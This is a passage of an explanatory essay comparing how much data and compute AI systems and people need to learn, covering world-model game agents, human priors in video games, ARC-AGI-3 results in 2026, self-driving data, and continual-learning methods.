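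The system plays for a while, records what happened and trains the prediction network to match the record. Before each move, it tries several actions in the prediction network instead of in the game. It repeatedly drops the weaker half and looks further ahead along the rest. Suppose the proposal network gives three actions probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the search finds that they lead to 2, 5 and 8 points. Following those probabilities would earn 4.1 points on average, while the best action earns 8. The system plays the best action and trains the proposal network to propose it more often, so the next search starts from better proposals.

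It also goes back over old recordings, using its improved networks to estimate more accurately how good each situation was, so one minute of real play can provide many rounds of training.

Planning fails when the model is wrong, because the search favours actions whose results the model overestimates. Early in training, or when the experience is very recent, Wang and colleagues limit this problem by using the points the system actually scored. For older experience, they use the search's estimates.

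A model of the game can also make a player more flexible. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) conjectures that a skilled player of the Atari game Frostbite could switch to a different goal with little or no extra practice, because the player already knows how the game works and only needs a new plan. A system that has learned only which button to press in each situation would have to learn the new task from scratch.

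A model doesn't help a system find rewards it has never come across. In Private Eye, a detective must return scattered items to the right places, so random button presses earn almost nothing. Rewarding the system for reaching unfamiliar situations can help. DeepMind's Agent57 used such rewards in 2020 to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a larger Atari set, but it needed up to 78 billion frames for a single game, or about 41 years of play. A successor also beat the benchmark on all 57 games in 2022, with 390 million frames, or 75 days of play. Better methods had cut the practice needed 200-fold in two years, but it was still far more than two hours.

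#### Minecraft from recordings

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes many stages, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first system to do it without human recordings or a planned series of easier tasks. Every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, but they have already learned the game, so dividing one figure by the other would exaggerate the gap in learning speed.

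DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), its only training data was 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions and notes of events such as making a tool. A transformer first learned to predict what the screen would show after each action. It then learned to imitate the players and to predict which events would count as success in 20 tasks. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, and training strengthened the actions that led to more predicted success.

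Dreamer 4 started each attempt in the real game with nothing and had an hour to play. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of attempts and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. That is poor by human standards, but better than an OpenAI agent that had learned from about 100 times as much video. Dreamer 4 still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions when the researchers gave it the players' mouse and keyboard data for only 100 of the 2,500 hours.

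Byrnes would count imagined practice as extra data, as he would repeated passes over a text. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns. By his count, Dreamer 4 greatly reduced the contact with the real game needed for learning, but not necessarily the total amount of practice.

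### What people already know about games

People also bring existing knowledge to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters, then changed its appearance without changing the shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each main version without being told the goal.

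| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures disguise the platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look misleading, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders are disguised and all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
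| Decoy blocks surround the plain blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

General assumptions helped more than specific knowledge. Hiding what the objects were added 2.5 minutes to people's playing time, while hiding both this and which blocks were objects at all added nearly 6. Almost everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so with plain blocks. In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay, and the average of 20 minutes may be too low because it leaves out those who quit.

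The researchers also compared people with a curiosity-driven learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with the cues disguised, while the program needed about 4 million either way. Removing the cues cut people's lead from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even with the 11-fold slowdown in the larger game, people would have been more than 100 times faster than the program, if it had been able to solve that game. Those players still knew that things fall and that an arrow key moves a character, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would learn with no relevant knowledge.

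#### Building the assumptions in

If prior knowledge explains people's lead, giving a program similar knowledge should close the gap. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried this with a program called EMPA. They built in the assumptions that a game contains objects of different kinds, that things happen when objects touch, and that some events win or lose the game. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 games, so identifying the right one takes about 125 bits of information.

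EMPA gets those bits by looking for informative events. If it has never seen the player's character touch a blue square, it plans a route to one and watches what happens. It keeps the set of rules that best explains everything so far and uses those rules to simulate its plans. The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using this measure of learning efficiency:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

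In a game called Bait, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, for an efficiency of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A standard learning program took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and never completed the others. Its efficiency was at most 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, more than 1,500 times lower than EMPA's. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and beat people on about two-thirds of them. The standard program was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

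The comparison favours EMPA in two ways. It received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. It also described the rules in part of the language the researchers had used to write the games, so the correct rules were always among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues show that the right assumptions can make learning very fast, but choosing those assumptions is much easier for a few dozen similar games than for the real world.

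A newer example has similar limits. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents a puzzle solver that has no neural network and relies on built-in ideas about objects and shapes. It solved 13.3 percent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. That is very little computing, but leading systems that use language models now solve more than 85 percent of the test's puzzles.

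### Unfamiliar games in 2026

ARC-AGI-3, a test introduced in March 2026, measures how quickly a system learns a game it has never seen. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules or stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts people and machines on the same scale by counting the actions each needs to solve a game they are new to. According to *Schema* (2026), the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number taken by first-time human players. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that needs 80 actions where people need 40 gets about a quarter of the credit. A score of 100 percent means completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

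Scores rose from almost nothing to that level within nine months:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
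| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The first two rows come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

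In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it grows too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's scores. The model completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its parameters were the same, so a better way of remembering its own experience was enough to make it learn much faster.

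Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything they had seen so far, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13 to 95 percent, partly because the system replayed games on which it had scored poorly and kept the better score. GPT-6 Astra also wrote compact rules for the games, in its own shorthand. These models learned much as EMPA did, but they were not given a language for writing the rules.

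Action counts leave out money and prior learning. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while a person could play them for a few dollars each. The model had also trained on vastly more text than a person reads, though the human testers had a lifetime of experience. The models have matched people's ability to learn a small new environment once they already know a great deal, but the training that gave them this ability needed as much data as before.

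### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example of people's data efficiency. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but British learners who pass the test average about 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software. The table converts these distances to hours at assumed average speeds of 20 miles an hour for Waymo, which drives mostly in cities, and 30 for Tesla.

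| Experience | Hours |
|---|---|
| A learner's driving practice | 20 to 70 |
| A 16-year-old's waking life | About 90,000 |
| Training data in a Waymo study of 2025 | 500,000 |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 10 million |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 330 million |

Many of the fleets' miles serve to prove that a car is safe rather than to teach it. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − 1.09 × 10^−8)^n, which falls to 5 percent at about 275 million miles. Newly qualified drivers never have to provide such evidence, though they crash more often than experienced ones.

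The Waymo study is therefore a better guide to what learning requires, although its models only predicted traffic and planned a route through it, without processing camera images. The study used 500,000 hours of driving, which is at least 7,000 times as long as a learner practices but less than six times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake.

#### Life before the first lesson

A teenager already knows what a pedestrian is, that a ball rolling into the road may have a child behind it, and roughly how heavy objects move. Counting those 16 years shrinks the gap with Waymo's fleet from at least 140,000-fold to about 110-fold. Patel thinks the gap is still at least 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold after including them, which fits Tesla's total better than Waymo's.

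Byrnes accepts that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's whole history is unfair. But he argues that even after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, no existing general learning method could learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours in real cars. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

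#### The computer in the car

Another possible explanation is that self-driving software has to run on a small computer in the car. The computer in many Teslas has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if it held nothing else. The human cortex has nearly 5,000 times that many synapses. A company can use far larger models to simulate traffic during training, but the model that steers must fit on the car's computer.

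Model size may matter more here than for leading language models. The scaling law for text implies that a small model trained well past the optimal amount of data for its size can need over a hundred times as much data as a model of unlimited size to reach the same performance. Waymo's researchers found that, as compute grows, the best size for a driving model grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data, while for text the two grow at about the same rate. One critic of Byrnes gives a 60 percent chance that a method like EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, if it were scaled up to need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer.

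A developer could test this by training a very large model on little data and letting it drive in a simulator, where it wouldn't have to fit into a car. Until someone does, the car's small computer is a plausible explanation for part of the gap. It can't explain similar problems in robotics, where the computer can be in another room. Patel points out that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one.

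#### Missing methods

Driving companies already use learned models of their environment. Waymo trains its driver on billions of simulated miles, partly in a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates realistic scenes, and Tesla has built a simulator from its fleet's video. So the data gap remains even when driving systems practise inside a learned model, as Dreamer does. Byrnes and his critic agree that some methods are missing, especially for building a world model that applies what it knows to new tasks and keeps learning from experience. They disagree mainly about whether those methods will need a lot of computing power.

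### New work with fixed parameters

A person who starts a new job keeps improving for months, but a deployed language model usually starts every task with the parameters it had when training ended. What it learns during a task stays in its context window and is lost afterwards unless something saves it.

The simplest remedy is to let the model write notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files that persist beyond its context window. It scored 75.6 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using one workstation graphics card and no training on the test games. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's paper prize with a different form of memory, a complete record of what the model saw and did that it can search with code.

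Notes work well for rules and facts, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which of two designs will be easier to maintain. The model also has to find and reread the right note each time, which takes up part of its context window. Updating the parameters would avoid both problems but create another.

#### Why new learning erases old

A network uses the same parameters for many things, so changing them for one purpose can damage another. For example, a tiny model might multiply each of two inputs by its own weight and add the results. With both weights at 1, it correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). The model is then trained to output 3 for (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that output, so training raises that weight to 3. The model now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of the correct 2.

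Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers. Training on the new example alone can't find them, because that example doesn't push the second weight to change. Mixing in the old example would push it to change. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same effect in a small network that forgot how to add one to a number after learning to add two. Developers can prevent this forgetting by repeating old material alongside the new, but this takes extra compute and requires keeping the old data.

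#### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*Self-Adapting Language Models*, a June 2025 paper by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT, trained a model to write its own study material. The model read a passage, wrote out its implications and updated its parameters on that text. Further training rewarded the model for writing that helped it answer questions correctly without the passage. It answered 47 percent of questions correctly, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passages themselves. But as it studied more passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

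Sparse memory updates reduce forgetting by changing very few parameters. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta and Berkeley tested this idea on a model with a large table of memory slots, where each token uses only a few slots. When the model learned new facts, they updated only the slots that these facts used much more than ordinary text did. In the tiny model above, this would be like storing the new answer in a third weight that the old example doesn't use.

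The model then answered a separate set of factual questions to test how much it had forgotten. Updating all the parameters lowered its score by 89 percent. Training only small additions to the network, a common method that needs fewer computing resources, lowered it by 71 percent. Sparse updates lowered it by only 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This is the clearest evidence so far that forgetting can be reduced, though it concerns short facts rather than skills.

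Test-time training updates a model while it reads. In a December 2025 version by Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, the model repeatedly trains itself to predict the text it has just read, which compresses that text into some of its parameters. Earlier training sets starting parameters that make this learning work well. With 3 billion parameters and texts of 128,000 tokens, the model gained as much from the long context as a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse than the transformer at finding a specific detail hidden in the text. It also discards the updates when the text ends, so by itself the method improves short-term memory rather than producing lasting learning.

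Nested Learning, from Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google in November 2025, divides a network into parts that change at different speeds. Some parts update every few tokens to pick up current information, while others change rarely and protect older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, had 1.3 billion parameters and averaged 57.2 percent on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.3 percent for a transformer of the same size. Titans, an earlier design by some of the same researchers, had already achieved most of that gain, scoring 56.8 percent. These tests measured ability after ordinary training, so they provide little evidence about whether Hope could learn a job over several months.

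In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues proposed showing a model a demonstration, recording how it answers with that help, and training the same model to answer that way without the demonstration. The training text is close to what the model would have written anyway, so its parameters need to change less. One model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method takes more compute than ordinary training because the model has to generate answers as it learns.

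All of these experiments used fairly small models and a limited number of lessons. If a product used such methods to give each customer a model with different parameters, the company would also lose much of the saving from serving many customers at once. Sparse updates would reduce this loss, since customers could still share most of the model.

### Does learning from little data need a lot of compute?

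Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough. He bases this mainly on his view of what computations the brain performs, and to a lesser extent on the brain's efficient use of data.

The guess is compatible with the low end of Carlsmith's range. A leading consumer card, the RTX 5090, can perform about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year at full speed. If the brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s, 32 years of its computation comes to 10^22 FLOP, which the card could do in less than two years. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the card would need about 160 years. The card's 32 gigabytes of memory are far less than the cortex's estimated 88 terabytes, but more than the few gigabytes a person could take in over a lifetime at 10 bits a second.

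Some small systems learn surprisingly well from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, using one RTX 5090 for an hour and a half. It solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles in the first ARC test but only 7 percent in the second. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters and no prior training had reached 35.7 percent on the second test's public leaderboard by December 2026. The puzzles are narrow and need no knowledge of the world, so these results are weak evidence that one graphics card could train something as capable as a person.

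Byrnes's critic replies that learning more from each hour of experience usually takes more compute. EfficientZero V2 searches through imagined moves before each real one, Dreamer 4 practises in a simulated world, and a model that writes its own study material uses compute to generate it. This is one reason the critic's estimate is so much higher than Byrnes's.

Better methods can improve the use of both data and compute at once, however. On a set of simulated movement tasks, Wang and colleagues found that EfficientZero V2 did about as well as a leading rival with the same amount of experience, but used 32 imagined states per decision where the rival used 9,216. GPT-6 Astra showed a similar pattern in the standard set-up, scoring 62.7 percent for $26,000 at its highest reasoning setting and 38.6 percent for $48,000 at a medium setting, because more reasoning before each action let it take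 far fewer actions. Any given method therefore involves a trade-off between data and compute, but that doesn't fix the amount of compute needed to learn like a person. Nothing so far comes close to showing that the compute needed could fall as low as Byrnes expects.

Patel argues that AI companies can make a great deal of money without solving the problem. It would make no sense to train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. If training costs $1 billion and the model handles 10 billion sessions, training costs ten cents per session. The same reasoning applies to driving. Ten billion miles spread over a million cars is 10,000 miles each, less than an average American drives in a year, and every car can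 use what the others have recorded.

The cost is justified only for tasks that many customers share. A company with an unusual billing system may have few examples to learn from and nobody to split the cost with, so a worker who can learn the system in a week has an advantage. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, involve such problems every day, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.
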